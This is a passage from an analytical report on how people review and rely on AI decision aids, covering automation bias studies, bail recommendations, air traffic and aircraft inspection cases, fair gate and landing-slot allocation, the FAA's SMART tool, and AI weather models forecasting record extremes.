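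The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Across all rounds, the cadets switched more often when the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) than when it said that the adviser was still being tested (4.6%). The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference to either group.

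Kahn and colleagues think military education probably explains part of the gap, but the comparison can't establish that. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing may be wise to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores only partly addresses this.

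The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful. It is based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is roughly the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. If all those rounds were counted, they include some in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

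An older review that Kahn and colleagues cite reported that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, which would make the break-even point even harder to reach.

### Effort and attitude

Agreeing with a system is often less work than disagreeing with it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of that extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

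People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. Anyone could have looked up the right answer, so automation bias can occur even when the question isn't hard.

The result also complicates the idea that staff should justify every override in writing, because the extra work may discourage some correct overrides. An organisation that counts only the overrides staff make would not notice the ones they were discouraged from making.

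### Who takes the blame

A recommendation can change a decision without giving the decision-maker any new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this in Kentucky, where a checklist already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The checklist stayed the same, and high-risk cases received no recommendation. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

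Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of release without money bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points more than it did for high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, so some of the increase might have come from judges who had previously ignored it.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright looked at cases close to the cut-off between moderate risk (13 points) and high risk (14 points). Before the law, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the chance by 12.7 percentage points. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants with 14 points. Judges seem to have used the ratings in about 80% of cases even before the law, and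 allowing for the remaining cases gives an effect of 30–40%.

If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, this one should have had almost no effect, because judges could already see the rating. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame for a release that went wrong. In a simple model, a judge requires money bail when

P(misconduct) × blame for misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

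The left side is the probability that a defendant released without money bail will commit misconduct, multiplied by the blame the judge would face. The right side is the probability that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail, multiplied by the cost of that detention to the judge. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame is 10, while the chance of detention is 50% and its cost is 3. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. If the judge can point to an official recommendation, the blame might fall to 5. The left side would then be 1, and the judge would release the same defendant without money bail.

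The results fit this model, but nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the state legislature, or because an override required a reason. Albright bases the liability explanation partly on remarks by New York judges, who routinely said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. The same pressure can also work against release. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let someone go after a system had rated them as high-risk.

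Judges still decided for themselves after seeing the advice. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whose decision matched the recommendation rose 15 points from 31%, so more than half still received a decision that went against it. The judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also overruled their algorithm often. The decisions that changed were in borderline cases, and the state chose where to put the cut-off. To match the existing rate of release, it would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, a much stricter policy based on the same predictions.

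This may also help explain why the admissions officers who saw randomly chosen scores hardly reacted to them. The scores came without a recommended decision that an officer could later cite in defence.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, summarised by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, found that a person and an algorithm together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. In an earlier review of 53 articles, people with an algorithm's help performed best in only 16. These results fall short of the usual hope for decision support, which is that a person and an algorithm will correct each other's mistakes.

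This standard is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as algorithms improve. If a planner is right 70% of the time, an algorithm 90% and the planner with the algorithm 85%, the advice has helped the planner a great deal, but the pair still counts as a failure because the algorithm does better alone. The standard suits an organisation that could let the algorithm decide alone, but not one that must keep a person in charge.

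More recent work suggests that the result depends on which advice people receive. Most algorithms recommend whatever would be best if everyone followed the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a designer should also consider what the person would have done without advice, and when they are likely to listen. Advice has no effect on someone who would have made the same choice anyway, and it does harm if it leads them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

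Suppose a gate planner makes 100 decisions and gets 80 right, while an algorithm would get 85 right. The planner is confident about 70 of the decisions and unsure about 30.

| Decisions | Planner alone | Algorithm alone | Advice only when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 confident | 65 right | 63 right | 65 right |
| 30 unsure | 15 right | 22 right | 22 right |
| Total | 80 right | 85 right | 87 right |

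If the planner follows the advice only when unsure, the pair gets 87 right, more than either gets alone. This works only if the planner's confidence is a good guide to accuracy, which it was not in Zurich.

In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. The best algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow it only when uncertain. People who used it did better than people without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone. Results from the field experiment on loans and the 2025 car-parts experiment also favoured people and algorithms working together.

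These studies do not refute the average result in the 2024 meta-analysis, since a few successes are compatible with many failures. But they give organisations a reason to consider more than the algorithm's accuracy. An airport that tests a new system only on past flights would not learn whether its advice improves the planners' decisions.

### Advice that fits a controller's habits

Experienced staff may find it hard to accept advice that goes against their own habits. MAHALO, a European research project, tested this with 36 working air traffic controllers in two countries (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*). The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In later simulations, controllers received advice based on their own style, the average style of their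 group, or a calculated optimum.

Controllers responded more positively when the advice kept aircraft about as far apart as they themselves preferred. Advice based on the group average did not increase acceptance or agreement. The researchers also varied the amount of explanation on the display, showing a simple line, a diagram, or a diagram with text. More explanation did not make controllers respond more favourably overall, but it helped them see whether the advice matched their preferences. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that explanation can therefore reduce acceptance.

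How often controllers accept advice is a poor measure of how good it is. Suppose one controller usually leaves eight nautical miles between aircraft and another leaves six, and both distances are safe. If a system recommends eight to the first and six to the second, both will probably accept, but the advice will have changed neither decision and will have preserved the differences between people that a consistent algorithm is supposed to remove. Advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the controller would have done, and the controller is less likely to accept it then.

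Personalised advice can still be useful. When several solutions are equally safe, a familiar one may be quicker to understand and carry out, and an earlier project found faster responses to such advice. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that systems look for the best solution, adapt it to the controller where appropriate, and explain why when they recommend something different. They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided. Early advice is more useful to a busy controller, but Agudo's results suggest that it is also more dangerous when it is wrong.

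CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a European Commission summary of the project, reports that the controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it first.

### Signing for someone else's check

People cannot always inspect the advice. In another case from EASA's survey, an airline introduces a new structural material that engineers can't assess by existing methods. A drone scans the aircraft, and an AI system marks each section green (sound), red (unsound) or amber (for manual inspection). The respondent is the engineer who must sign that the aircraft is fit to fly.

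Of the 199 people who answered the question about acceptance, 49.3% leaned towards accepting this arrangement and 35.2% towards refusing it. Berlenga sorted the objections into 283 points, of which 47 concerned where the engineer's responsibility ends, how to manage accountability, or why an engineer should answer for the AI's check. One respondent was willing to certify that the automated check had taken place, "but not the quality of the result". Another wanted the system's producer to share responsibility for any accident. A third respondent said that people become useless once their only job is to monitor a machine.

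These objections are strong because the engineer has no independent evidence about a section marked green. The signature shows that someone received the system's answer, but it can't show that anyone judged whether it was right. In Kentucky, a recommendation may have relieved judges of blame for decisions they could make themselves, whereas here the engineer who signs takes the blame for a decision that the system has effectively made.

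An engineer in that position might demand extra inspections of everything or sign whatever comes up green, and neither would be much use as a check. A signature would mean more if it covered something the engineer could verify, such as whether the scan was complete and the amber sections had passed a manual inspection. Someone else would then have to answer for the accuracy of the green lights. In a separate case about responsibility in critical situations, respondents put the organisation that deploys the system first, at 34%, and the human user last, at 13%.

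### Losing the skill to disagree

Disagreeing with a system takes skill as well as information, and people may lose that skill if the system does most of the work. EASA's case about a cyberattack describes an air traffic controller in 2035 who supervises an automated system and practises in a simulator every three months. The controller has to intervene only about once a year, in minor events, until an attack disables the system in heavy traffic. Of the respondents, 52.9% were uncomfortable with their ability to cope and 48.8% distrusted their skills without the system. People who rejected the situation most often asked for regular manual practice, and some wanted to practise with live traffic because they thought occasional training could not replace it.

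These answers show that professionals expect to lose skill, but not how much they would lose or how quickly. Most respondents had never worked in such conditions, and many were not controllers. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that working with AI can improve performance at the time but leave people less motivated and more bored when they return to working alone. That could erode their skill, but the finding doesn't measure whether it does. Testing controllers on the same manual task before and after a year with the system, alongside a group that continued to work without it, would measure any loss directly.

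Even a moderate decline in a reviewer's ability to catch mistakes could matter. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer in the break-even calculation has to catch more than 45% of its mistakes to reduce the total number of errors. A reviewer who catches 60% when the system is introduced but 40% a few years later would at first reduce the total and later increase it. The organisation might not notice, because overrides would fall and the system would appear to be improving.

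## Decisions that affect competing commercial interests

When two airlines want the same gate, one will lose even if the system's data and calculations are correct, so a reviewer may find no mistake to fix. The manager then has to know whether an impartial rule can settle who gets the gate, or whether someone must weigh the airlines' interests and bargain with them.

### Four flights and two near gates

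Suppose an airport has two near gates, a 3-minute walk from the connecting flights, and two far gates, a 9-minute walk away. Four flights arrive at the same time. Airline A operates two, each with 100 connecting passengers, and airline B operates the other two, each with 40. Both airlines pay the same fees, and the airport knows every passenger's itinerary.

| Who gets the near gates | Total walking (passenger-minutes) | Average walk, A | Average walk, B |
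|---|---|---|---|
| Both of A's flights | 200 × 3 + 80 × 9 = 1,320 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| One flight from each airline | 140 × 3 + 140 × 9 = 1,680 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Both of B's flights | 80 × 3 + 200 × 9 = 2,040 | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

A system that minimises total walking time gives airline A both near gates. This advantage comes from the objective, so cleaning the data can't remove it. Giving each airline one near gate treats them equally but adds 360 passenger-minutes of walking.

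Airline A can argue that the system is fair because it counts every passenger's time the same, and that giving each airline one near gate would send 60 more people on the long walk. Airline B can answer that it pays the same fees for a worse service. Both want impartial treatment, but A wants it between passengers and B wants it between airlines. The airport can't determine which kind of impartiality it owes by collecting more data about walking.

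The objective also takes no account of how small the difference in passenger numbers is. Moving one of A's flights to a far gate and one of B's to a near gate adds six passenger-minutes for each extra connecting passenger on A's flight. If A's flights had 41 connecting passengers each and B's had 40, equal treatment would add only 6 passenger-minutes, but the system would still give A both near gates every day.

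This can reinforce itself. If travellers avoid connections with B because of the walk, B's flights might drop from 40 connecting passengers to 30. Equal treatment then adds 420 passenger-minutes instead of 360, and the new data, which are also accurate, make A's claim look stronger.

### Landing slots in bad weather

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a harder version of this problem, because it doesn't know what each flight is worth to its airline. When a storm cuts the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the FAA holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a landing slot. One flight may have a crew close to its legal limit on working hours, and another may be bringing in the aircraft for that evening's transatlantic service. The airlines know these things, but if the FAA asked them which flights were urgent, each would have good reason to exaggerate.

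Until the late 1990s, the FAA allocated slots in the order of the arrival times that airlines had most recently reported. This penalized airlines for reporting problems honestly. If an airline reported that a mechanical fault would delay a flight, the flight moved down the queue and could be delayed twice, first by the repair and then by the wait for a slot. If an airline reported a cancellation before the FAA allocated the slots, the cancelled flight got no slot, so the airline had none to reassign to its other flights.

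Suppose flights A1, B1, C1 and A2 are due in that order within a few minutes of 9:00, and the storm leaves one slot every ten minutes from 9:10. Airline A has decided to cancel A1.

| Slot | Old rule, A reports the cancellation | Old rule, A keeps quiet until it has its slots | Ration by schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | B1 | A2, in A1's place | A2, in A1's place |
| 9:20 | C1 | B1 | B1 |
| 9:30 | A2 | C1 | C1 |
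| 9:40 | Free | Free, but the FAA learns this late | Free |

Under the old rule, reporting the cancellation makes A2 land 20 minutes later than if A said nothing. Airlines therefore held back such reports, and slots went unused because the FAA learned too late that they were free.

In 1998 the FAA and the airlines began to use *ration by schedule*, as part of the collaborative decision making programme. The FAA allocates slots in the order of the published schedule, so an airline keeps its slots even if it reports a delay or a cancellation, and it can swap its own flights between them. Airline A gets the 9:10 and 9:40 slots whatever it reports, and can openly put A2 in the 9:10 slot.

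B and C land ten minutes later than they would have if A had been honest under the old rule. In effect, the new method entitles A to what it could previously get by hiding information. B and C gain when they cancel their own flights, and all the airlines gain when the FAA hears about an empty slot in time to fill it.

Sometimes an airline has no flight that can use the slot it gives up. If A2 were not due until 9:25, it couldn't land at 9:10. A second procedure, *compression*, deals with this by moving other flights forward and giving the airline a later slot in return. B1 moves from 9:20 to 9:10, C1 from 9:30 to 9:20, and A2 from 9:40 to 9:30. All three land ten minutes earlier, so A has a reason to announce the cancellation promptly. A later addition lets an airline offer to give up a slot on condition that another of its flights gets a better one.

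The FAA divides the slots by a simple rule, and each airline weighs its own flights against each other. The FAA therefore never has to judge whether one airline's crew problem matters more than another's transatlantic flight. Bargaining took place over the rule itself, before anyone knew whose flight the next storm would delay.

The rule still favours some airlines. Flights already in the air are exempt, and so are many that start far away, since the forecast may change before they arrive. If 20 flights are due in an hour when only 10 can land, and 5 are exempt, the other 15 compete for 5 slots. An airline whose flights are mostly short then bears more of the delay. Assigning slots by schedule also favours airlines with many flights, and an airline with only one has no other flight to swap with. Europe's *user-driven prioritisation process*, which lets airlines rank their own flights when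 delays are unavoidable, has the same problem.

An airport could apply the principle by giving each airline one near gate and letting the airline choose which of its flights uses it. In the original example, this choice does not reduce total walking, because each airline's two flights have the same number of connecting passengers. But suppose A's flights have 150 and 50 connecting passengers instead of 100 each. If A puts the larger one at its near gate, total walking is 1,380 passenger-minutes, against a minimum of 1,320. Equal treatment then adds 60 passenger-minutes of walking, down from 360 in the original example.

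### The FAA's AI tool for routes and schedules

In September 2026 the FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an AI tool that predicts, before aircraft take off, where traffic will exceed capacity. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and recommends changes to schedules and routes. It also recommends the best order for arrivals, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica. Ryan reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026) that FAA staff can consider the changes hours or days ahead. In the longer term, the agency aims to deal with delays weeks or even months in advance, according to its *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

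*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) explains that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the relevant air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. *The New York Times*, quoted in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026), describes the controllers themselves as free to heed or ignore the advice.

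SMART started with flights at Washington's three main airports on 21 September. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 centres that manage traffic between airports. By its count, SMART had helped to find better routes for 180 flights, each of which took about 10 minutes less on average and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) attributes all 180 to the Washington area.

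These numbers are small, at 30 hours of flying time over 50 days from fewer than four flights a day. They cover only the flights that SMART helped to reroute, so they don't show whether other flights waited longer or how often managers rejected the advice. The FAA has described only one of the flights, a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth, and did not identify its operator, so nobody outside the agency can tell from this information which airlines gained.

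The expansion also came early. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had said a 90-day test would precede any wider rollout, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the tool until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. The announcement a month later didn't address their questions about testing and training.

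Airlines have been more positive about the tool in public than in private. Their trade group, Airlines for America, predicted fewer delays and cancellations, and United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said the tool could significantly reduce both in bad weather, as Shepardson reported in *US FAA head meets with airline CEOS* (2026). Politico found that after about three months of near-weekly meetings, carriers still didn't know whether they could opt out. They worried that the FAA might cancel or reschedule more flights to relieve bottlenecks. Officials eased their concerns by promising a limited start.

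Bedford said in October that the FAA did not intend to "nationalise" airline schedules. CAPA's *FAA Administrator* quotes him as saying that it would "provide recommendations to the airlines on their own schedules". But the FAA can also order airlines to change their schedules. In April 2026 it told airlines at Chicago O'Hare to cut 300 daily flights because of congestion. An airline that receives a recommendation to move its 5 pm departure may reasonably wonder what will happen if it refuses.

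The controllers' union supports the project, with reservations. "Humans will separate airplanes," said its president, Nick Daniels (Ryan, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, 2026). He added that controllers had never had a system to help them manage the national airspace before the day begins. He has also said that they should stay sceptical until they have the software. Controllers are mostly concerned about safety and control, and care little which airline gets the better departure time.

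These decisions matter a great deal to the airlines, though some of SMART's advice needn't set them against each other. A shorter route through empty airspace helps one flight without harming another. Departure times and the order of arrivals do put airlines in competition, because two aircraft can't use the same runway at the same moment. Suppose two flights want to land at 5 pm, one with 180 passengers and one with 70, and one of them must wait ten minutes. Delaying the larger flight adds 1,800 passenger-minutes of delay, while delaying the smaller one adds 700. A system that minimised passenger delay would move the smaller flight every time, as the gate system did with airline B.

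There is no public evidence that SMART does this. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists efficiency, punctuality, lower fuel use and more capacity among the tool's benefits, and mentions making room for new airlines. It gives no measure of how evenly the tool should share delays between carriers. It also refers to the FAA, airlines and other operators agreeing on the most efficient routes and departure times, so airlines may get a chance to object.

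The local managers who make the final decisions cannot easily notice a commercial bias. Suppose one airline has 10% of the flights but receives 300 of the 1,000 delays that the system recommends in a month. If those delays are spread evenly over 22 centres, each centre sees about 14, and every one may look sensible. Only someone who adds up the delays by airline across the country would see the pattern. The FAA could publish those totals, along with each airline's share of flights, without revealing any airline's commercial plans.

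It would also help to settle doubts about the supplier. Air Space Intelligence, which won the $875 million, 12-year contract for SMART and the data system behind it, already sells routing software to Alaska, Delta and United. In Rose's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Alaska says the software saves it roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, and one of its managers recalls that dispatchers were sceptical until they saw the results. That experience is a reason to choose the company, but it also means the FAA's tool for advising every airline comes from a firm with three of them as customers. Nothing suggests that the company has favoured them, but their competitors could fairly ask for evidence that it hasn't.

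### Ways to share the loss

Once an airport or regulator decides that firms as well as passengers deserve fair treatment, it can act on that in several ways. The table applies five of them to the original gate example.

| Remedy | Average walking per day (passenger-minutes) | Main opening for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness term in the objective | 1,320 or 1,680, depending on its weight | Lobbying over the weight |
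| Daily rotation of both near gates | 1,680 | Control of the rota |
| Compensation by formula | 1,320 | Inflated claims |
| Trading from one near gate each | 1,320 if the airlines trade | Deals that shut out rivals |
| Appeal to a manager | Depends on the appeals | Private influence |

A *fairness term* adds a penalty for inequality to the quantity that the system minimises:

total walking + *w* × gap between the airlines' average walks

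If A gets both near gates, its passengers walk six minutes less on average than B's, and the total is 1,320 + 6*w*. If each airline gets one near gate, there is no gap and the total is 1,680. The system therefore gives them one each when *w* is above 60. Whoever sets *w* that high has to say openly that closing a one-minute gap between the airlines is worth more than 60 passenger-minutes of walking. A would lobby for a low value and B for a high one, but their rivals and the public could see the value chosen, and it would apply on every shift.

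The term also makes it harder for an airline to gain near gates by overstating its passenger counts. If the system minimised only walking and relied on the airlines' own counts, B could claim 101 connecting passengers per flight and get both near gates. With *w* at 70, B would have to claim more than 170, which would be easier to disprove from boarding records.

Rotation needs no weights. If A has both near gates one day and B has them the next, average walking is (1,320 + 2,040) ÷ 2, or 1,680, the same as when each has one near gate. Rotation is most useful when there is only one thing to share, such as a single gate beside passport control. But the turns have to be worth about the same. A planner who wanted to help A could give it Fridays and holidays. Drawing the order by lot and fixing it in advance would prevent this, but an airline that operated under two brand names might still ask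 for two turns.

With compensation, the airport keeps total walking at its lowest and pays the airline that loses, as one of EASA's respondents suggested. Suppose the airport values a minute of a passenger's time at €0.50. Compared with giving each airline one near gate, A gains 600 passenger-minutes (€300) and B loses 240 (€120). The airport could charge A an extra €200 and pay it to B, which would leave both airlines better off. B's passengers would still have the long walk, and B might not pass the money on to them.

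The formula also leaves out losses that only B knows about. If the longer walk costs B five customers a day at €80 profit each, its real loss is €520, and a payment of €200 covers less than half of that. The airport can't take B's word for the extra €400, because B would have a reason to overstate it.

*Trading* avoids that problem, because B can refuse. Each airline starts with one near gate and may sell it. If walking is all that matters, A will pay up to €300 and B will accept anything over €120, so they should reach a deal. If B would really lose €520, it keeps the gate unless A offers more, and nobody has to check B's accounts. American airlines already trade landing slots during storms, although they barter rather than pay cash.

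Trading is only as fair as the starting shares, which somebody still has to choose. It can also hurt firms outside the deal. Two established airlines might trade near gates between themselves for years so that a newcomer never gets one. A rich airline might pay more than a gate is worth to its passengers in order to push a weaker rival off the route. An airport that allows trading should therefore publish the deals, limit how many gates one airline can hold, and reserve some for newcomers.

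Of the five remedies, only appeal to a person can deal with something nobody anticipated. B might have a flight tonight with 15 wheelchair users, whom the system counts as ordinary walkers. A manager can give that flight a near gate within minutes, while a change to the objective could take months. But appeals are also the remedy most open to favouritism. The manager may hear the reason in a private phone call, the airline that loses its gate may never learn why, and a large carrier can employ someone just to make such calls. Unlike the retailers' overrides, these decisions often have no agreed measure of success.

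An airport could limit the damage by telling the losing airline the reason for each change, since that airline has the strongest motive to challenge a bad one. It could also give each airline a fixed number of priority requests a month, in proportion to its flights, and grant them without asking for reasons whenever a gate is available. Airlines would save their requests for the flights that mattered most to them, and the manager wouldn't have to judge whose reasons were more convincing. The airport would need a separate rule for the wheelchair users, who should not have to depend on whether their airline has a request left.

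## Decisions about hazards and rare events

A badly chosen gate delays passengers by a few minutes, but a missed crack or a late turn at sea can kill people. Accidents are also rare, so there are few to learn from. If a system clears 1,000 crane lifts and none goes wrong, its true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. The sensors behind the advice can fail, and the person who has to notice may have only seconds or minutes to act.

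### When one error costs more than the other

The earlier break-even rule, that more than half of overrides must be right, assumed that both kinds of error cost the same. Suppose instead that a system has cleared an operation and a reviewer thinks it might be unsafe. Let q be the chance that the reviewer is right, S the cost of a needless stop, and H the extra cost of missing a hazard rather than stopping in time. Going ahead costs qH on average, and stopping costs (1 − q)S. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

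qH > (1 − q)S, which is the same as q > S ÷ (S + H)

If missing a hazard is ten times as bad as stopping needlessly, the break-even chance of a hazard is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9.1%. Above that, the reviewer should stop the operation even if it is probably safe.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cleared cases, 50 are unsafe, and a reviewer catches 60% of the unsafe cases and stops 5% of the safe ones.

| Policy | Hazards missed | Needless stops | Total cost (needless stop = 1) |
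|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Follow the reviewer | 20 | 47.5 | 247.5 |
| Stop everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |

When a missed hazard and a needless stop cost the same, the same reviewer did more harm than good. Here the reviewer still increases the number of errors but halves the total cost. The company doesn't need to know the exact cost ratio, because this reviewer helps whenever a missed hazard costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a needless stop.

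However, high stakes don't always justify a review. If a missed hazard costs ten times as much as a needless stop, the review lowers the total cost only when more than about 8 in 1,000 cleared cases are unsafe. If only 5 were unsafe, the same reviewer would raise the total cost from 50 to 69.75. If a missed hazard cost more than about 45 times as much as a needless stop, the company in the table would do better to stop everything than to rely on this reviewer.

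The rule is much stricter about overriding the system's advice not to proceed. Someone who wants to go ahead anyway should be at least 90.9% sure that the operation is safe.

This reasoning applies only when stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a ship that turns away from one vessel may turn towards another. Any estimate of the harm from a needless stop then has to include the new danger it creates.

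### Whose sense of danger deserves trust

To apply the rule, a reviewer needs some idea of whether the risk is nearer 2% or 20%, and a reviewer in a hurry will usually rely on intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when to trust this kind of intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had started from opposite views. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options.

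They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People can feel just as sure when neither condition holds, so confidence is not a substitute.

Routine collision avoidance meets both conditions fairly well. Ships move predictably, and an officer who turns can see within minutes whether the gap is widening. Inspecting structures for hidden cracks is also regular, but an engineer who wrongly passes a part may not find out for years. Pilots get little practice at diversions, which are landings somewhere other than the planned destination. The 32 airline pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* had flown a median of 2,500 hours but carried out a median of only 1.5 diversions. Simulators can supply more practice,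 though how useful their feedback is depends on the quality of the simulation.

The same person can therefore be an expert in one part of a job and a novice in another. A ship's officer who has steered clear of thousands of other ships may never have seen a false GPS signal. Algorithms have a similar problem because they also need regular patterns and recorded outcomes to learn from.

### AI weather models and broken records

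Weather forecasting is one of the best tests of how AI handles out-of-distribution cases, because forecasters soon learn what happened and records are often broken somewhere. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models trained on past weather (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, a leading European forecast that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. They counted a record whenever a value exceeded the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, counting each place and time separately.

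Across all 2020 weather, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also tended to make errors on the same events, so comparing their forecasts would have given little warning. The team had first reported the result in August 2025, in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

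*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair. Developers had trained the AI models to minimise squared error, which a model does by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. The average is 37.8°C, so a model trained this way will not forecast a record even if its probabilities are correct. HRES is a single simulation, so it will sometimes show 42°C.

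The difference between a probability and a single-value forecast matters for decisions as well as for scoring. If a missed hazard does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary stoppage, a 30% chance of dangerous heat is ample reason to stop outdoor work, but a manager who sees only "37.8°C" doesn't know about that chance.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. They tested how well two AI ensembles predicted heat over land in 2022, compared with the European physics-based ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it.

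| Forecasts of record heat | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead (ideal: 1) | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in squared error of the probabilities, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

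The AI ensembles were clearly better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. A simple correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses, but it then predicted too many records. The AI advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The ranking also became mixed when the researchers judged the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather. The study covers only one year and one kind of extreme.

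Even the older AI models may have contained more information than their forecasts showed. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) estimated how accurate each model could be after an ideal statistical correction, and GraphCast beat HRES for every type of record. These estimates show only potential accuracy, because the ideal correction depends on knowing the outcomes.

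These results weaken the claim that AI fails on records, but they don't show that it can handle truly new conditions. A record in one place may resemble weather elsewhere in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly for this reason. A stricter test is to remove the worst events from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most severe kind. The paper's own rainfall generator did produce storms as extreme as those withheld from its training. However, the researchers had instructed it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster would not know in advance that one was coming.

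A model can also forecast one part of an extreme event well and another badly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, but it tended to underestimate peak winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately. A port that relied on FGN alone would have a good idea of where a storm was going but might prepare for weaker winds than it got.

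### The hurricane specialist's job

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) tested AI models with its partners before using them in operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service, and began using them as guidance in 2025. The Miami television station Local 10 reported in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms that year better than the NHC's official forecast at nearly every forecast length. The NHC's own review, quoted by the Miami Herald, found that the model was only slightly better, and at short range. The Herald also reports that an AI model predicted both the path and strength of Melissa, the season's most dangerous hurricane, better than traditional methods.

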